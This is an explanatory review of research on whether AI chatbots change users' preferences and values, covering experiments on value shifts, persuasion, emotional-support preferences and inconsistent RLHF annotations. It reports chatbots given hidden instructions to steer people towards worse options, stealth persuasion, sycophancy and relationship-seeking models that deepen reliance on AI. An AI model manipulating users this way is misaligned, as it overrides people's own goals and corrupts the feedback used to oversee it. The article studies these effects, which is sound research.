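Neither the UK trial nor the spending trial shows that people's preferences changed. A person may follow advice because it tells them how to get what they already want or because it changed what they want, and either can lead to the same action.

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose the nurse in Leeds cares about her career and about being close to her family, and gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. She scores each city out of 10 on both, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

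- Leeds: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2
- Melbourne: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

She would stay based on these numbers. Suppose the chatbot then points out that the post comes with long holidays and paid flights home. She raises Melbourne's family score from 3 to 6, which brings its total to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8, so she decides to go.

Alternatively, suppose she learns nothing new about either city, but the chatbot dwells on how rarely such a chance comes along. By the end of the evening she gives her career a weight of 0.7 and her family 0.3:

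- Leeds: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6
- Melbourne: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

She goes in this case too. In both cases, she would tell the researchers three weeks later that she had followed the advice. Her ranking of the two cities flips both times, but only the change in weights alters what she cares about. If the chatbot's behaviour caused that change, it is an induced preference change. The difference matters for alignment because a system that tells her about the flights is serving the goals she came with, while one that shifts her weights has changed the goals it was supposed to serve.

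Much of the advice in the UK trial probably worked like the news about the flights, since somebody who asks how to sleep better already wants to sleep better. The same explanation fits the spending trial, because most people want to avoid running short of money and may have seen cutting back as a way to do so. But five minutes of talk about tight budgets could also make a person more anxious about money, and so care more about savings and less about a holiday. Spending records would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which one happened.

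In Baldinger's (2026) *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, AI advice is more likely to have given investors better means to their goals than to have changed those goals. A wealth management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, and Baldinger linked investors' conversations with it to their trades. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors lost by diversifying too little, by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among those with less diversified holdings. Because Baldinger measured this loss at a given level of risk, investors who wanted the best return for the risk they were taking got closer to that goal. Baldinger estimated these effects from differences in when investors started using the assistant, not from a randomised trial. The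 trading records also can't show whether some investors stopped enjoying picking stocks.

The advice may have affected household spending but not donations because advice can more easily help people pursue their goals than change those goals. How much to donate depends heavily on what a person cares about, while a household budget leaves more room for practical tips. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

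Advice that leaves people worse off might seem like better evidence of a change in what they want. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice on 233 people. For decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend, participants rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best under the scenario's constraints. Some participants got a neutral adviser, and others got one with hidden instructions to promote a worse option, either with or without established persuasion tactics.

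According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the manipulative advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight. People can't have switched because they learned a better way to meet the scenario's needs, since the option they moved towards met those needs less well. But a false belief could explain the switch, even if what they wanted stayed the same. For example, a person who wants to avoid subscriptions may choose a fitness tracker because they wrongly think it doesn't have one. In the nurse's case, the chatbot would have invented the flights home, and she would go to Melbourne with her old weights and a wrong score.

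Depending on the adviser and the kind of decision, between 75.6% and 86.8% of participants still called the manipulative advisers helpful. Training a model on those ratings would have rewarded the bad advice.

### What a trial would have to measure

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the nurse, before and after the conversation, what she expects life to be like in each city and, separately, how much career and family matter to her. If only her expectations change, she has learned something or been misled, and researchers could check the facts to find out which. A change in how much career or family matters to her would mean that she has come to want something different.

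Comparison groups would help identify the cause. One group should get no advice, since people sometimes change their minds in three weeks anyway. Another should read the facts from the conversation as a plain list. If the list changes people's expectations as much as the chatbot does, but only the chatbot changes their weights, then something other than the facts is responsible. The researchers could also randomly assign the chatbot to argue for going or staying. If people's weights follow whichever side it takes, the chatbot is influencing what they want, not just helping them think.

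People may not report their weights accurately, so a later choice would be a useful check. If the nurse now cares more about her career and less about her family, she should also be more willing to take a promotion that means working at Christmas. If she changes her mind only about Melbourne, the cause is more likely a belief about Melbourne. The follow-up would need to last months, because a shift that fades within a week is hardly a new preference.

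Asking the nurse in the first round to weigh her career against her family may lead her to construct the weights that researchers are trying to measure. Some participants should therefore skip that round, so that researchers can see whether answering it changes how people respond to the advice. Others should answer it twice, a few days apart, before they talk to any chatbot. If a person's two answers differ widely, she probably had no settled weights. The chatbot would then have helped her form a preference where she had none, and it would be wrong to say either that she "learned how to get what she wanted" or that she "came to want something else".

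## An experiment on whether talking to a chatbot changes what people value

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured what 200 American adults cared about before and after most of them talked through a problem with a chatbot. A comparison group, similar to the one a trial of the nurse's case would need, read a list of considerations instead. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their questions and methods before collecting data. The chatbots weren't arguing for any side, so the experiment tests whether a conversation can change people's priorities when nobody intends it to.

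The participants did not discuss their own lives. They advised strangers, whose problems the researchers took from real posts on the discussion site Reddit:

- Job: someone has the offer of a better-paid, more senior post in another city, but likes their present city and has a partner who likes it too.
- Family: an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
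- Moving out: a 23-year-old has signed a tenancy agreement two hours away, but he pays half of his family's rent and does most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability.

In each problem, as in the nurse's, a person's own interests conflict with their ties to other people. All participants got the same three problems, which made their answers comparable, and writing advice made them think the conflict through.

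### Three rounds of advice

In each round, participants read one problem, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Only the second round involved AI:

1. Everybody wrote their advice alone.
2. Before writing, 150 people discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about it.
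3. Everybody wrote alone again, about a new problem.

The researchers told all three chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" for participants, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same message, asking for the main things worth weighing, so that no participant began by revealing which way they leaned. Participants then typed what they liked until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

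The control group read its text in the same chat window, under the same "AI assistant" label, so reading a machine's list of considerations can't by itself explain a difference between the groups. But the fixed text only restated points from the original post, while the chatbots could raise new ones, and the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the round. The new points, the extra time and the conversation itself could each have contributed to the result.

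### Turning values into a score

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. People read short portraits of someone who cares about a particular thing and rate how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues split the full version's 57 portraits into three sets of 19, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. In a pilot study with 100 people, scores from each set closely tracked scores from the whole questionnaire.

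Seventeen of the 19 portraits in a set fall into four groups:

| Group | Typical concerns | Portraits per set | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | 4 | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | 3 | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | 5 | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Care for other people and the wider world | 5 | Social |

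The main score is the average rating of the seven personal portraits minus the average of the ten social ones. Suppose the nurse's average ratings are 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence:

- Personal: (4 × 4.5 + 3 × 3.5) / 7 = 4.07
- Social: (5 × 4 + 5 × 5) / 10 = 4.50
- Score: 4.07 − 4.50 = −0.43

A negative score means she puts social values first, as the average participant did in the first round. If she then rated each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changed nothing else, her score would rise to zero.

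The score measures her value priorities, the relative weight she reports giving to different values at that moment. Psychologists distinguish these from her lasting values, which usually change slowly over years. Momentary priorities depend more on the situation and better predict what a person will choose in it.

### A shift that faded by the next problem

After the conversations, scores had risen more in all three chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Dividing these differences by 0.84, the first-round standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 respectively. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% to 69% of it. Earlier experiments changed people's priorities by similar amounts,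 but they were designed to do so, for instance by asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a named value.

Most of the rise came from self-enhancement. Participants rated achievement and power as more like them, but they did not report caring much less about other people. The result therefore depends largely on three portraits per person per round, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a longer questionnaire.

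By the third round, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third rounds, while the control group's rose by 0.11. The control group's move towards personal values closed about a third of the gap. Thinking about three such conflicts in half an hour may have caused this shift. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small lasting effect.

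Participants' values moved in the same direction, but people started from different places and the researchers found no sign that their rankings of values converged. By the third round, people in the chatbot groups differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Their advice did not converge either. On a map of how similar the texts were in meaning, the problem explained 81% of the variation and the choice of chatbot or fixed text explained only 0.6%. Yet each participant's advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's replies than with the same model's replies to somebody else about the same problem. A developer who checked only whether users' advice was becoming more alike would have missed the shift.

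User ratings would not have revealed it either. Participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, an amount that chance could produce, though a study of 150 chatbot users could miss a modest link.

### Where a neutral chatbot's lean might come from

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on their own values. Other researchers have found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of rich Western countries, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement. Query theory suggests that a chatbot could pass on values through the order in which it lists considerations. But the experiment did not establish a mechanism, and borrowing from the chatbot's replies did not explain whose values shifted.

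In a voice experiment, an uninstructed chatbot also moved people. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, recruited 616 people in Britain and asked whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, and a control group recorded their own views. Compared with the control group, opinions moved as follows:

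| Instruction to the chatbot | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| No position | −0.37 |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

When the chatbot had no assigned position, it moved people about as much as when it was told to take the position that feminism had gone too far, but in the opposite direction. Frantzi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model already leaned toward one side and was better at defending it. When it had to say that feminism had gone too far, it cited less evidence, hedged more and changed the subject more often. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which has since been retired. Its control group heard no AI arguments, so the experiment can't show whether conversation moved people more than a written summary of the same points would have.

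*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found less of an effect. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more, argued for less or stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for less, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. The fall with the neutral chatbot did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Even a clear fall would have been hard to interpret, because the study had no group without a chatbot. A neutral chatbot's influence probably varies with the topic, and perhaps with how firmly people already hold their views.

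### When the chatbot takes a side

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about a contested issue with a biased writing assistant. Both the participants' texts and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned towards the assistant's view. In later work on biased assistants, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, warnings did not protect people from this influence, and suggestions that appeared as people wrote changed their opinions more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, report that conversation was also more persuasive than static messages in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, which also tended to be less accurate.

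The effects of some deliberate attempts to influence people seem to last much longer than the shift in value priorities. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did poor work. Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

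The chatbot argued for a stricter view with participants whose initial rating was below 5, and for a more lenient view with those whose rating was above 5. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 in the group that started below 5 and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 in the group that started above it. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 6.8.

The immediate effect looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts that participants had not discussed, and ratings of those acts barely changed on the day. Over the next two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, while ratings of discussed acts held steady. This narrowed the gap between them, and the check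 did not measure how much of it remained.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides better evidence for a lasting effect. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version made people more positive about social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

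Opinions on a topic may outlast a change in priorities because people can remember an argument about social media and reuse it. The thinking partners gave no general argument that achievement matters more, so participants may have had little they could apply to the next problem.

### Advice from an adviser people distrust

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people resist a chatbot they think poorly of. It used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. The chatbot gave half of them sensible answers and the other half absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work.

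Participants noticed how bad the absurd answers were. But when the same chatbot then gave ordinary advice about a dilemma, they followed it as much as the other participants did. In a third study, obviously bad reasons made advice less persuasive, but good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

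That habit protects people from nonsense, but probably not from the shift in priorities. A thinking partner that lists sensible considerations gives people no recommendation to reject and nothing absurd to make them suspicious.

In the voice experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot found it more persuasive and closer to their own views, but their opinions did not change more than other participants' did. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions, because Frantzi and colleagues did not assign it at random and it appeared in nearly every conversation.

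### Does a brief shift matter?

The change in value priorities may be harmless. It faded within minutes, and a film or a phone call with her sister might affect the nurse just as much. She also has to resign, apply for a visa and find somewhere to live before she goes to Melbourne. That would take weeks, long enough for her lasting values to return and for her to notice that she doesn't want to go.

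On the other reading, the shift matters because it happens while people are deciding. In the earlier calculation, the nurse prefers Melbourne to Leeds once the weight she puts on her career, relative to her family, passes 0.57. An evening's conversation that raises that weight from 0.55 to 0.60 would change her choice, while one that raises it from 0.40 to 0.45 would leave her in Leeds. Her priorities may be back to normal by morning, but by then she may have accepted the offer. Someone who consults a chatbot about every awkward choice would often decide in this state, and a small shift in the same direction each time could change many of their close decisions.

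Much of the second reading is untested:

- Decisions. Rahman and colleagues did not score which option participants recommended. Somebody could rate achievement more highly and still tell the stranger to stay with his partner.
- Personal stakes. Participants had nothing to lose by their advice. The nurse might hold on to her priorities more firmly, or she might talk for longer and reveal more, and so shift further.
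- Duration. The third round brought a new problem as well as a delay. The shift may have faded because participants started thinking about something else, in which case it could last all evening for a nurse who keeps thinking about Melbourne.
- Repetition. Regular users might shift every time, get used to the effect or drift further with each conversation. A single session can't distinguish between these, and trials of longer exposure have only begun to.

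The main experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that small attempts at persuasion add up. For eight weeks, an everyday chatbot subtly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation, and the effect did not clearly grow from week to week. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded.

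But the subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Users who want help with a personal decision raise it themselves and may discuss it at length, so a chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

Even a shift that fades within minutes is a problem for a developer if the system asks people what they want before it fades. The nurse presses the thumbs-up button at the end of the conversation, when any shift is likely to be strongest. A profile of her values drawn from the same evening would also record the chatbot's influence as if it were part of her values. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's priorities before they talk to the system, or asking again after a delay.

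## A month of daily conversations and the growing preference for AI

The nurse could talk about Melbourne with her sister instead of a chatbot. Her choice between them also reflects a preference, and using a chatbot may change it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two short experiments and a 28-day study, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*.

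### Talking to the listener they didn't choose

In the experiments, American adults recalled an emotional experience from the past month and rated what they would expect from an AI and from a human stranger as listeners. They then said which they would rather talk to. In the first experiment, 69.6% chose the AI, and in the second, 63.2% did.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to an AI or a human, regardless of which they had asked for, and told them which they had got. The pairs chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listener was another participant, who was given the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic. The assignment was not perfectly random, because people moved to the AI if no human was free within three minutes, and a technical error affected some of the first experiment.

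Afterwards, participants chose a listener for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Among the 328 people who had originally wanted a human, those who got the AI instead were also more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human.

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, which means that past choices or experiences influence later ones. Talking to a human also influenced later choices. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the people who talked to the AI had asked for one, so the share choosing AI hardly rose. Among those who talked to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the two questions described the human option slightly differently and no group skipped the conversation. Still, much of the gap between the groups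 seems to come from people who moved towards humans after talking to one.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university that also favoured human contact. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-year students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue after the study ended, perhaps partly because a human partner can text first.

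### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In the short experiments, people made their second choice right after the conversation, so the effect might have faded by the next day. The 28-day study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, is a better test of whether preferences change for longer. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of conversation:

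- Personal: a daily prompt about the participant's own life, such as what they felt grateful for.
- Non-personal: a daily prompt on a subject such as how historical events shaped modern technology.
- Open-ended: anything the participant liked.

At the start and end of the study, participants said who they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one. The table shows the results for the 981 people in the analysis.

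| Conversations | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

At the end of the month, 43.2% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 19.0% of the non-personal group, so the odds of choosing AI were about 3.2 times as high in the personal group. After adjusting for people's initial preference and whether they used text or voice, Shi and colleagues put the odds ratio at 3.03 (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38). For open-ended compared with non-personal conversations, it was 2.25 (1.55 to 3.25). The odds of choosing a human were lower after personal conversations than after non-personal ones, with an odds ratio of 0.56. They were also lower after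 open-ended conversations, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Most people still wanted to talk to humans. Participants could tick several options, so those who newly chose AI may have chosen it in addition to humans rather than instead of them. At the end, the percentages in the personal group added up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% of that group ticked both.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the study, notes that it had no group without a chatbot. The non-personal group partly makes up for this, since a holiday or a change of season should have affected all three groups. The differences between the groups at the start are a bigger concern. The 11-point gap in initial preference for AI between the personal and non-personal groups is larger than random assignment would usually produce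 in groups of about 330. Dropouts and exclusions may have contributed, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Adjusting for initial preference helps, but it can't correct for every other way the groups may have differed.

The open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, although an AI classifier labelled only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A few such conversations may be enough to shift people's preferences. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four of the five researchers argue that most people start using AI for emotional support while asking it for something else. For example, somebody asks for help with a tense email, mentions how upset they are, and gets a kind reply.

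In the study, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. But the researchers did not assign validation at random. People who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their problems and so received more validation.

### Learning, habit or a different desire

Participants may have learned that AI was a better listener than they had thought. They may have grown used to it, so that turning to it took less effort. Or they may have come to want something different from a listener, such as constant agreement.

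The short experiments provide good evidence of learning. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and found it less judgmental than expected. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as people who had chosen AI had rated it before their conversations. People who talked to a human found their partner much less judgmental than they had feared, but those who had asked for a human received less emotional support than they had expected. Expectations about support and judgment were the best predictors of people's first choice, so changes in these beliefs could plausibly explain changes in their second choice.

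But the belief ratings can't rule out a change in what people wanted. They are like the nurse's scores for Leeds and Melbourne, not the weights she gave to career and family. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as support and confidentiality only before the conversation, so we can't tell whether those weights changed too. They also rated only the partner they got, so those who talked to the AI never said what they then expected from a human. Shi and colleagues report no comparable belief ratings for the 28-day study.

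Getting used to confiding in ChatGPT might explain the 28-day results. Just getting used to ChatGPT doesn't, because the non-personal group also used it every day and its preferences hardly moved. Emotional dependence is a less likely explanation, at least at typical levels of use, because Fang and colleagues found that the personal group reported less dependence on the chatbot than the open-ended group, even though the personal group's preference for AI rose slightly more.

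A chatbot can also change what people expect from each other. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort, and felt less need to discuss the matter further. In the researchers' three-week trial of 1,364 people, the sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask those close to them, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral chatbot. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of this difference, while feeling more certain did not help explain it. Users of the sycophantic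 chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent as much time with other people. They may have learned something true about how hard it is to be understood, or they may have begun to expect as much validation from friends as a sycophantic chatbot gives.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can come to want AI more without liking it more. The researchers adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make versions that were more or less relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to these versions every weekday. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet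 people who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They also became increasingly sad when conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better.

People felt less understood over time with all versions of the AI. If they had only been learning that it was a good listener, that feeling should have held steady or grown. It did grow with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, so the pattern may depend on the model and the conversations. The pattern also varied between people. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of their participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and 45% as both wanting and liking it more.

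They also tested people who had only one conversation. A month later, interest in AI companionship did not detectably differ between those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version and those who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. This is a reason to doubt that the effect of Shi and colleagues' five-minute chats would last without further use.

### Does it matter how much the chatbot knows?

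A chatbot that remembers a person's problems might be harder to give up. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, tested this with 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

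People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. This happened in all three groups, and personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. Contrary to expectation, people were initially less willing to follow advice from the personalised chatbots. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory of past conversations mostly had no effect. Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than what the chatbot knows about a person.

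The study found some evidence of a shift away from humans. Both the group with no personalisation and the group with memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile showed no similar fall. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

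By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any human adviser. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question about AI changed. Before the study, participants were asked about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and afterwards about the one they had just used for five days. The questions about humans stayed the same, and comfort with human advisers fell, but every group used AI, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Some of the daily topics might have contributed, such as a draining relationship or a time when somebody hurt the participant, but they can't be the whole explanation because the questionnaire group discussed them too.

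Together with the 28-day study, these results make it more likely that repeated use changes how people feel about AI as a confidant. They offer much less support for the claim that such use turns people away from one another.

### Credit for demand the system created

Suppose a developer counts how many people want to discuss personal problems with its chatbot and can do so. Over four weeks, the count per 1,000 people would rise from 316 to 432 among people like those in the personal group and fall from 202 to 190 among people like those in the non-personal group. The increase of 116 could come entirely from people changing their minds while using the chatbot, even if the chatbot hadn't improved. A developer who compared the two groups would still conclude that the chatbot should bring up people's feelings more often.

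The same objective would penalize a chatbot for suggesting that the nurse call her sister, if the nurse then came to prefer talking to her sister. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends that chatbots make such suggestions and that companies stop judging emotional conversations by time spent or return visits. It also proposes telling new users that regular use may change whom they turn to for support, though being told this may not amount to consenting to the change.

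If using AI makes more people want to confide in it, average user ratings could also rise without any improvement in the answers. In the short experiments, people rated the AI's empathy more highly when they had asked for an AI, although an AI judge found its replies equally empathetic either way. Kirk and colleagues add that developers usually collect ratings after single interactions, when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing.

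Whether the chatbot deserves credit for the extra 116 people depends on why they changed their minds, and formal rules for scoring changed preferences have to account for this. If the nurse has learned that the chatbot listens well, her later preference is better informed and there is a good case for satisfying it. If a month of flattery has made her impatient with her sister, the chatbot would get credit for a desire it produced. Going back to her first preference isn't safe either, because many people in the short experiments avoided human listeners for fear of being judged, and five minutes with a stranger showed them they had been too pessimistic.

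## Annotators who rate the same answer differently

An annotator with a settled view of an answer should rate it about the same when they see it again. Most training datasets can't show whether annotators do this, because the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated identical or very similar items. They argue that developers often train on ratings from people who had no preference, or who formed one only because the task required it.

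### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions, months apart, were close to random. Researchers call an answer from somebody who holds no view a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response and propose ways to detect each:

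| Response | What the annotator is doing | Test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without a view, because the task demands an answer | Show the same item again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Building a view from whatever the item brings to mind | Ask again in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
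| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, rushing or misusing the scale | Change the order, and look for high ratings of obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, which may not be fully formed | Check that it survives time and rewording, fits related views and predicts behaviour | Train on it |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce the same ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues also look at the content of the answers being rated. Annotators have little reason to like a chatbot's "hello" more on one day than the next. A neutral answer to a political question can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator has in mind.

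A developer scores an annotator's consistency over time as the fraction of repeated items that the annotator answered the same way. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other can count as the same. With only two options, someone who answers at random will match their earlier choice about half the time, so a score near 0.5 suggests non-attitudes.

An annotator with a real but weak preference can also score low. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator who values encouragement one point above a question picks it 73% of the time. If she makes the comparison twice, independently, she gives the same answer only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A developer would need well over a hundred repeats of this kind to distinguish her reliably from somebody tossing a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which would add about 5% to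 the cost of a typical project. That is enough to find people who answer almost at random, but not to distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" judgments were much less reliable than their "much better" ones, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" judgments. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out close calls.

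### A greeting, a role model and a reactor

The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them then talked to some of 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

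Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (like the greeting), 14 as constructed preferences (like the Kanye West answer), 4 as measurement artefacts (like the repeated question), and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

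Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that the two prompts in three of these pairs were equally harmful:

| Subject of the pair | Average rating of each prompt | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
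| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. In the remaining four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, for example by asking for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

### Problems with the figures

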